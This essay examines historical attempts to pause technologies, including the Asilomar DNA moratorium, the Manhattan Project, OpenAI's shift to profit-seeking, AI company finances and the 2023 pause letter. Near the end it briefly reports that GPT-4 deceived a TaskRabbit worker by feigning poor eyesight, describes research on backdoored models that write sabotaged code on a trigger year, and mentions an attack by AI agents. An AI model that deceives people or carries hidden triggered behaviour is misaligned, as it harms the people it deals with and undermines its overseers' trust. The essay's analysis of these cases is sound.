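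Any laboratory with the plasmids and the skill could have continued the experiments. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium despite widespread consternation. He was its main author, and nobody policed it, so "universally" is probably stronger than anyone can verify.

The later guidelines got much of their force from research funding. David Baltimore, another of the signers, told Grace that the NIH provided upward of 90% of the research money at the time, and it could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the rules. The 1974 pause came two years earlier and had no penalties attached, but the field was small and its leaders had signed the letter. A biologist who continued the experiments could get credit for the results only by publishing them, which would have revealed the breach. Scientists also worried that legislators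 would restrict their work if they did not restrain themselves.

Companies were less of a threat than people feared. The guidelines never bound them, but Berg thought companies followed the rules more closely than most universities did, because neighbours would have picketed any plant that didn't. In the early years, companies also had almost nobody who knew the technique. Competition among academics was harder to restrain. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified.

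The pause did little to set back research. Seven months passed between the letter and the conference, only two types of experiment stopped, and rivals paused too. By 1980, volunteers were testing insulin made with the new method. Watson came to regard the whole effort as a mistake, and the dangers did turn out to be slight. Berg noted that scientists did hundreds of millions of experiments over the next 30 years without any documented harm to public health.

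The episode shows that researchers can sometimes hold back promising work, but it is weak evidence for any stronger claim. Nobody was trying to stop the technology, and Berg and his co-signers did not have to keep the pause going for years while giving up more and more by waiting. Grace doubts that they could have. She notes that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky, and that Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

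Restraint also became harder once the research could make money. Congress considered restricting the research but, according to Berg, lost interest when Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, began to sell shares. This fits Hughes's account of technological momentum.

### The bomb project continued without its rival

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, did not pause. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but by late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project. *Rotblat Account* describes how Rotblat, a Polish physicist working with the British team, then asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos. He had already heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

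Rotblat was able to leave the project, but doing so was unpleasant. Security officers produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of the file was invented. The intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and later moved into medical physics. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in Science, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

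Rotblat wondered why the others stayed. They most often told him they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

The Manhattan Project did not slow when the race with Germany ended, so the race cannot be the whole explanation. The project went ahead because Groves and his superiors had other uses for the bomb, which supports the strategy view. The money, factories and staff were also in place by then, so finishing the bomb required fewer decisions than stopping. Rotblat left, but his departure had no visible effect on the date of the first test. Delaying the test would have required persuading the people who were paying for the project, or a large share of the scientists at once, as Berg did in 1974.

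### Technologies that people left alone

Grace (2022) later made a much broader case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which argues that restraint is ordinary because people pursue only a small fraction of the technologies open to them. In one of her examples, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She adds that economic forces can be weak even where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

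Human reproductive cloning is the best known of Grace's cases. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and many countries banned the cloning of people soon afterwards. No one has produced a confirmed human clone, even in places without a ban. The technical obstacles were serious at first, but Chinese researchers cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, so difficulty explains less of the restraint than it once did. Grace stresses that countries reached similar positions without an explicit agreement. But the demand for human clones may be small, and few governments or companies would gain much from being first.

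AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has tried to put figures on what people gave up. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three studies by Jeffrey Heninger. According to the first, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by limiting global warming and cost $1–10 billion a year, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. According to the second, deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but medical ethics and review boards stood in the way. The third covers nuclear power, where safety rules have made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.

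The main reason to discount these large numbers, which AI Impacts itself gives, is that it is unclear who could have collected the value. A vaccine maker would not have earned all the benefit of ending a pandemic a month earlier, while an AI company expects to sell what it builds.

Maas, who studies the governance of new technologies, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. Such a list shows that this happens but, like Barnett and colleagues' list of inventions, can't show how often. Cases of scientists halting their own work appear to be much rarer. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, which is by its own description lightly researched, finds at least two.

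### When restraint failed

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built up an enormous programme to develop them. The convention had no inspections, and the Russian government admitted the violation only in 1992. Grace cites reports that the work included engineering microbes to spread more easily and to resist antibiotics and vaccines. Some of this was close to what Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists not to do. They had kept biological warfare off the agenda at Asilomar because they felt they had no control over it.

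This is good evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view in cases where military advantage is at stake and nobody can verify compliance. But the United States had given up its own offensive biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the United States still had nuclear weapons as a substitute, but it did stop without its rival and survived the Soviet cheating.

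In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, an international summit that Baltimore chaired had called making gene-edited babies irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. The norm failed to stop one researcher, but clinics did not rush to copy him.

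The harm a single breach can do depends on the technology. Two gene-edited children do not endanger everyone else, and AI Impacts notes that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built. One sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Grace makes a similar point about leaking laboratories. If a microbe that causes stomach aches escapes once a month, halving the rate halves the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape would end civilisation, halving the rate only delays the end by a month.

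### How far the comparison with AI holds

Berg thought the Asilomar model would not work for later controversies, partly because they involved economic self-interest. AI is a more extreme case, because private investors supply most of the money and the companies compete for customers. No body comparable to the NIH backed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, thought by 2003 that even biologists would find a voluntary consensus far harder to reach, because their field had grown and commercial pressure had increased.

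More groups may have been able to break the 1974 pause than could break a pause at the frontier of AI now. Any competent laboratory with the right plasmids could have broken the 1974 pause. Many people work on AI today, but few companies have the chips and money to train frontier models.

Governments can restrain privately funded work too. The law requires drug companies to run trials and nuclear plants to have a licence, which restrains them much as NIH grant conditions restrained biologists. AI Impacts warns, however, that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction, while a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine. An AI company can also profit from a model it uses only internally, whereas a biologist had to publish.

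Berg stopped his own experiments before he asked anyone else to, and the signers of the 1974 letter deferred theirs without waiting for others to agree. Berg believed the public trusted them because they stopped despite having every incentive to carry on. Amodei and Hassabis favour a conditional pause, which is a weaker commitment, though either of their companies would have more to lose by going first than the biologists did.

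## OpenAI and the money behind larger models

Berg doubted that scientists could repeat the 1974 pause in a field where economic self-interest was involved. OpenAI's founders tried to keep that self-interest out of their laboratory. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit, so that it would not need to earn a return, and its backers pledged $1 billion. Less than four years later it had a profit-making arm and $1 billion from Microsoft. The decisions in between are unusually well documented because Musk later sued, and the lawsuit made the founders' emails public.

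### The argument over who would pay

Altman started from something close to the momentum view. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He saw this as a reason to enter the race, because if AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first.

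By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. The non-profit collected only about $130 million in donations before it changed its structure. They considered forming a company with Musk in charge, but Sutskever and Brockman objected that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk told them to either do something on their own or keep OpenAI as a non-profit. Altman looked into selling a cryptocurrency, which Musk refused to support. Musk then wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, as its source of cash. The others declined, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

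In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested that July. The cap was generous, since an investor who put in $1 billion could receive up to $100 billion. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity", but lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that he had missed the time limits of three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and according to SFist's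 *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), an antitrust question about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money remained open.

At trial, OpenAI's lawyers showed that Musk had agreed in 2018 that the laboratory would probably need big investors. The founders fell out mainly over who would pay and who would be in charge, and much less over whether to build such expensive systems at all. They could have followed the example of the Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It stayed a non-profit and carried on with research it could afford. But it has never led the field, and a leading position is roughly what OpenAI would have given up by doing the same.

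### Why the 2020 scaling laws encouraged spending

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They measured a model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. For computing power, C, the relationship was roughly

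loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

The trend held over many orders of magnitude, despite what look like poor returns. A laboratory could therefore train small models, extend the line and estimate how well a much larger one would perform before paying to train it. Research that had depended on good ideas began to look more like building a factory. The formula did not cover how much a lower loss would be worth or whether anyone should pay for it.

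The published results can't explain OpenAI's first big fundraising, since Microsoft had invested six months earlier. They quantified a belief that the founders already held. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had also reported similar regularities in 2017. This looks like the simultaneous discovery that Barnett and colleagues describe, although the two teams were not independent, because Amodei had joined Baidu in November 2014 (Big Technology, 2025) and later joined OpenAI. Baidu knew about the pattern for years without building anything like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, so the knowledge alone didn't compel anyone to spend.

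Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, has given another motive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he and his future co-founders wanted to test a safety method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind of answers they prefer. The method did not work on the small models of the time, so they built bigger ones. The motive may well have been genuine, but it did not slow AI development. The same method later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users.

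Amodei left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders to be sincere, and he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Unlike Rotblat when he left the bomb project, Amodei started a competitor. OpenAI's founders had done the same because they distrusted Google, which was then ahead, and Musk did it again with xAI in 2023 because he distrusted the companies then in the lead.

### ChatGPT and the companies that had waited

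OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and few people at the company expected much of it. The journalist Karen Hao, author of the critical history *Empire of AI* (2025), reports that executives hurried it out partly because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot.

Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude earlier in 2022 and decided not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. Google had been demonstrating a conversational model called LaMDA since 2021 but kept it from the general public, and its managers worried that false answers would damage the company's reputation. Meta put a science model, Galactica, online two weeks before ChatGPT's release and withdrew the demonstration after three days of ridicule. OpenAI's executives could have waited too, as Anthropic and Google were doing from a similar position, and they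 could foresee little disadvantage in it.

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release and announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude in March. Microsoft invested billions more dollars in OpenAI in January and built its technology into the Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", which suggests he did not regret the pace. The competition view explains Google's reaction well, but it explains ChatGPT's release less well, because the competitive pressure on OpenAI at that point was at most a rumour.

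### How one model's costs depend on the next

Running a chatbot for millions of people is expensive, but most of the losses at AI companies have come from training the next model. In an example Amodei gave with round numbers, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. But in 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the successor, so it loses $800 million that year even though its first model made money. The last two rows below extend his example by assuming that every model earns twice what it cost.

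| Year | Revenue from the last model | Spending on the next | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025, if spending grows tenfold again | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2025, if the company trains no successor | $2 billion | None | +$2 billion |

On that assumption, the company makes a profit in any year when the next model costs less than twice as much as the last one, and a loss when it costs more. The losses therefore result from a decision about how much more to spend on each new model. The Decoder reports that Amodei described the losses as a deliberate choice, based on a belief that scaling would continue and that Anthropic had to stay at the front.

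By the end of 2024 the imaginary company has spent $1.1 billion and earned $200 million. Investors have covered the $900 million difference because they expect the second model to earn $2 billion. If the company then stopped training new models, it would finish $1.1 billion ahead, but if it trained a $10 billion model that earned no more than the second, it would finish $6.9 billion behind. Amodei estimated a 20 to 25% chance that progress would stall within two years.

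Stopping looks attractive in the table because the figures are based on customers staying for the year. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. A company that skips a generation might therefore do very well for a few months and then have a bad year.

Anthropic's accounts partly fit the example. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing, far more than its revenue. But in the first half of 2026 revenue reached $16.3 billion, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026) gives an operating loss of only $693 million. The $80.7 billion net loss that made headlines was mostly an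 accounting effect, because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that, of the nearly $9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in that half-year, $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use. Without the $5.9 billion, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion. Slowing down training would therefore have saved it a lot of money at first. It would have risked losing later revenue, but nobody outside the company can estimate well how much.

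### Bills that arrive before the revenue

AI companies have increasingly given up the freedom to change their budgets each year by committing to computing costs far in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of its purchase and lease commitments in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030. After the first year, the commitments up to 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). If revenue stayed at that level, it would not cover the average annual commitments after the first year, even before staff costs.

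Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

This is what Hughes called technological momentum, on a much shorter timescale than in the electricity networks he studied. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so managers who wanted to slow down in late 2026 would still face bills they had agreed to in 2025. But not all of the total is binding. By Yeni Şafak's count, Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion of it whatever happens, and much of the rest is in contracts that are cancellable or only planned.

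The contracts also require Anthropic to pay for computing power without requiring it to train more capable models. The company uses the same pool of chips for research and customers, and it says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. It could move chips from training to serving customers, or to safety research, and still pay its suppliers. But here too, customers prefer new models, at least while rivals keep releasing them.

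OpenAI's plans have been larger and have changed more. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, CNBC reported, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The figures cover different periods, so the cut may be smaller than it looks, but OpenAI did revise a figure that had seemed binding. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion earlier in 2026, and Nairametrics reports that by September it was seeking to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

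### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, about ten weeks after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had paid $83 a share, or about $93.5 billion in all, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

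Several of the private buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so some of their money will come back to them as payment. Google and Amazon are shareholders, suppliers and resellers. The International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than people expect: share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay debts, and suppliers would not get the revenue they had been promised. Slowing AI development for safety reasons could cause some of the same losses, so many companies besides Anthropic have a reason to oppose it.

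Selling shares does not, however, hand control to people who want faster growth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its disclosure to investors, says that a single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the board. The suppliers' shares carry no votes. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. So if Anthropic races its competitors, its founders and directors can't say that shareholders outvoted them.

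The founders have a great deal to lose if the share price falls. Business Today reports that each planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion. Employees also hold shares, and they may be harder to keep if the shares do badly. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pace development on its own, and that its business plan depends on AI systems that help build their successors.

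Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that Altman, by contrast, ruled out a listing in 2026 on safety grounds and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". This shows that OpenAI could delay a listing. It is weaker evidence of restraint in development, because OpenAI was raising private money in the meantime and, according to Yeni Şafak, wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first.

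### Would others have done it anyway?

Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI's leaders chose to pursue ever larger models and then persuaded everyone else that no other route existed. One alternative she describes is the work of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition for its own language from recordings its community gave willingly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that promises of AGI let firms put off asking whether their spending will ever be profitable, while governments help shield them from the risk. Karpf's view that technologies grow where there is money to be made also suggests that people are steering AI, because investors and governments decided where much of this money would be.

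The record supports the claim that people decided how AI developed. At each stage, named people had more than one option, and some of the options were cheap. Te Hiku Media's small speech system is weaker evidence on whether the large models would have appeared anyway, because it doesn't do what ChatGPT does and would not have stopped a richer company from building a chatbot.

One objection to the strategy view is that somebody else would have scaled up if OpenAI hadn't. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and Google had its own chips and enormous profits. Computing was getting cheaper every year. Within months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind, which Google owned, had trained a larger model, and companies in China, South Korea and Israel announced models of similar size in 2021. Once ChatGPT appeared, the demand was obvious. But most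 of these companies had seen GPT-3 before they announced their own models, so their speed is much better evidence of how fast companies can follow a leader than of how soon they would have gone first.

By Barnett and colleagues' own estimate, GPT-4 came two years after the computing power for it was available, so companies' decisions could have affected when it arrived. If it took two years even with OpenAI pushing, it might well have taken three or four without it. The extra delay would be as long as the one that Amodei says would greatly reduce the danger.

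Starting later might also have had drawbacks. Altman argued in February 2023 that starting early is safer, because a company that scales up later, when chips are plentiful, can advance faster than anyone can adapt. The argument has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with his later efforts to build as many data centres as he could. It also assumes that people would have wasted the extra years. Safety researchers might have used them, though they would have had weaker models to study.

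If OpenAI had not decided to scale up, Google would most likely have led, and large models would have arrived perhaps one to three years later. A popular chatbot might have taken longer still, because Google had an advertising business to protect and little reason to give the public a rival to its own search engine. Anthropic, whose founders learned to build large models at OpenAI, might not have existed.

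## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to pause training anything more powerful. The letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", and the phrase appeared in headlines almost immediately.

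### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute wanted all laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If companies could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling existing products, and most research could continue. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors".

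During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody could have met that standard in six months, and the institute conceded that the wider work on regulation would take longer.

The limit was also unclear, as Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run, which a regulator could have used. But OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4, so its competitors could not have known exactly when to stop. The institute also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Davidmanheim (2023) observed in *What's in a Pause?* that agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium means little if it has no details.

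The letter's best-known sentence claims both that laboratories can no longer stop racing and that they are building "digital minds" that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The first claim is about control of the pace of development, and the second is about control of the systems themselves. In March 2023 there was good evidence of a race, since Google had declared its "code red" only months before, but the evidence that AI systems might escape human control was mostly theoretical. Combining the claims made it easy for readers who doubted the theory to dismiss the race as well. The institute also raised the issue of public control, writing that decisions about AI development "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

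The institute evidently did not think the race was literally out of control, because it asked for a pause and listed human cloning among technologies that society had already paused. It also thought the companies "themselves would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to continue, which is the competition view. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, rejected the momentum view outright when Albergotti interviewed him about the letter six months later (*Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, 2023). He compared talk of inevitable superintelligence to psychological warfare, in which one side convinces its opponents that they are bound to lose.

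### Who signed, and what they expected

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three researchers at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Some early signatures were false, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. PC Gamer also reports that Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021.

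Musk signed too, although he had registered xAI as a company 13 days before the letter's date. His signature looks hypocritical, although xAI was far behind and could have obeyed the letter for six months without changing its plans. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the limit mainly affected OpenAI and gave other companies time to catch up. The institute thought six months was too short for them to do so.

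*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. The two Massachusetts Institute of Technology students sent 143 emails and heard from 37 people, almost none of whom had much hope of a six-month pause. One computer scientist, Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Some signatories wanted to alert regulators or the public, and others hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. The sample is small and the people who replied may not be typical, but Tegmark also told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and wanted people to feel safe discussing one. The letter did well by that measure, but these accounts also mean that many of its supporters were not seriously trying to stop anything.

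### What the laboratories did next

OpenAI came close to doing what the letter asked. In April, Altman said at MIT that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, though he complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance". In May he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). In November he told the Financial Times that the company was working on GPT-5.

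Altman did not present this as compliance with the letter, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it. OpenAI had also spent more than six months working on GPT-4 between training and releasing it, so a gap before the next model was normal. But if Altman's account was accurate, a public promise not to train GPT-5 for six months would have changed little for OpenAI, except that the company could not have changed its mind if Google moved faster.

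Google was developing Gemini at the time. In December it announced a version that it said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, so Google probably did some of the training during the proposed six-month pause. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, but neither was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so the pause would have allowed both.

Companies also used the time to prepare for larger models. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) called the pause "more like a firing gun", although the race had started before the letter. In the week the letter was published, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported that the largest companies were reducing the staff who examined the social effects of their products. Competition is a poor excuse for these cuts, because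 the savings must have been tiny compared with the billions Microsoft was investing in OpenAI.

Politicians mostly held meetings. At a U.S. Senate hearing on 16 May (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), Altman proposed that the government license models above some threshold of computing power or, preferably, of capability, which was similar to the institute's own proposals. Senator Cory Booker, one of the few people who could vote on such licensing, said "there's no way to stop this moving forward". The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, replied that some genies were out but there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles". Booker was describing the whole technology, which nobody at the hearing had proposed stopping.

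By September the White House had collected voluntary safety promises from companies, European legislators had strengthened their draft AI law, and Britain was preparing an international summit. Marcus pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The institute cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, as evidence of AI's dangers. They had argued that language models string words together in likely patterns without understanding them, and had warned of biased training data, environmental costs and readers who mistake fluent text for thought. They did not welcome the citation. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023), Gebru's research group, they called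 the race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", rather than "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

This strategy view exposes a weakness in the request. A pause changes the speed of development, but companies that resumed after six months with the same investors and goals would probably continue in the same direction. The institute wanted laboratories to refocus on making existing systems more accurate and transparent, but it gave them no new reason to do so.

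Both groups wanted outside regulation and ways to trace synthetic media to its source, and both thought the decisions too important to leave to technology executives. Bender and her colleagues added that academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money should not make the decisions either. They wanted a say for people AI already affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering its output. The institute sought limits on powerful future systems, while Bender and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for the harm their products were already doing.

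They also argued that talk of "digital minds" draws attention away from the people who build them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found some support for this in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, few of which discussed the power of large technology companies. Later survey experiments found little sign that such talk also makes the public care less about present harms.

The reply is weaker on rivalry. The profit a company can expect from a larger model depends on what its competitors release, so the profit motive is part of the race rather than an alternative explanation. Regulation that bound every company would deal with this, but only within the regulator's jurisdiction. Bender and her colleagues also dismissed the risks from future systems as "imaginary", which looks too confident after the attack on Hugging Face three years later. But OpenAI's staff chose to build and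 run the agents that carried it out, so the attack is also a good example of why builders should be accountable.

### What could anyone have done with the time?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their safety would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

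Some evidence supports him. Training on people's ratings had failed on OpenAI's early small models, and in Gan's model, delay helps only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime.

But researchers did find things to study. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model got a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve an anti-robot puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. In October 2023, Anthropic's own researchers published a method for picking out recognisable concepts inside a language model, which they demonstrated on a model with a single layer. Three months later, they reported that they had trained models to write sabotaged computer code when the prompt gave a certain year, and that standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models, which partly supports Amodei, but the models used in the study were available around the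 time of the letter.

Amodei's objection also leaves out most of what the institute wanted to do. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists the seven recommendations in its policy brief of April 2023:

- outside audits and certification
- regulation of access to computing power
- national AI agencies
- liability for harm
- measures against leaks of models
- more money for safety research
- standards for AI-generated content

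Only the safety research depends much on how capable the available models are. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in 2026 could also have started work in 2023, and would have had three years to learn how AI companies operate before the models became dangerous.

Six months would not have been enough to set all this up. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, Larsen (2023) thought a pause would be useful only if people used it to build institutions that kept reducing risk afterwards, and he did not call for one at the time. Governments could have started on most of the list without a pause but mostly did not, so it is far from certain that they would have used the extra time well.

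A better argument for Amodei's position is that governments and companies may tolerate only one pause, and should save it for when the models are most worth studying. An early pause would also delay AI by less than its full length, because companies would keep buying chips during it and could train faster afterward. But waiting has made a pause more expensive, since in 2023 Anthropic had few of the long-term computing commitments that it would have to keep paying for in late 2026. People could also justify waiting at any point by saying that the next generation of models will teach us more. Amodei thinks the models of 2026 are finally good enough to learn from, but in 2029 someone may well say they were too primitive.

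### From a pause to "the risk of extinction"

On 30 May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the three companies that had ignored the letter, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Altman had criticized the March letter for lacking nuance, yet the new statement was only 22 words long.

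The statement described a graver danger than the letter had stressed, but it made no demand of anyone in particular. It set no threshold or deadline and didn't mention a race or companies. The comparison with pandemics even makes the danger sound like something that happens to people, although the signatories included people building the technology. The organisers wanted to make it easier to discuss the worst risks openly, and leaving out the disputed remedies helped them get more signatures. Unlike the March letter, the statement let executives take the danger seriously in public without accepting any limit on their own companies. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament that September.

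### What the failed request proves

The executives of a few companies decided to continue, and they could have paused. OpenAI would have lost little by pausing if it really had no plans to train GPT-5. Google, which was trying to catch up, would have lost more. No leading laboratory publicly accepted the request, so we can't tell from this episode what would have happened to one that did.

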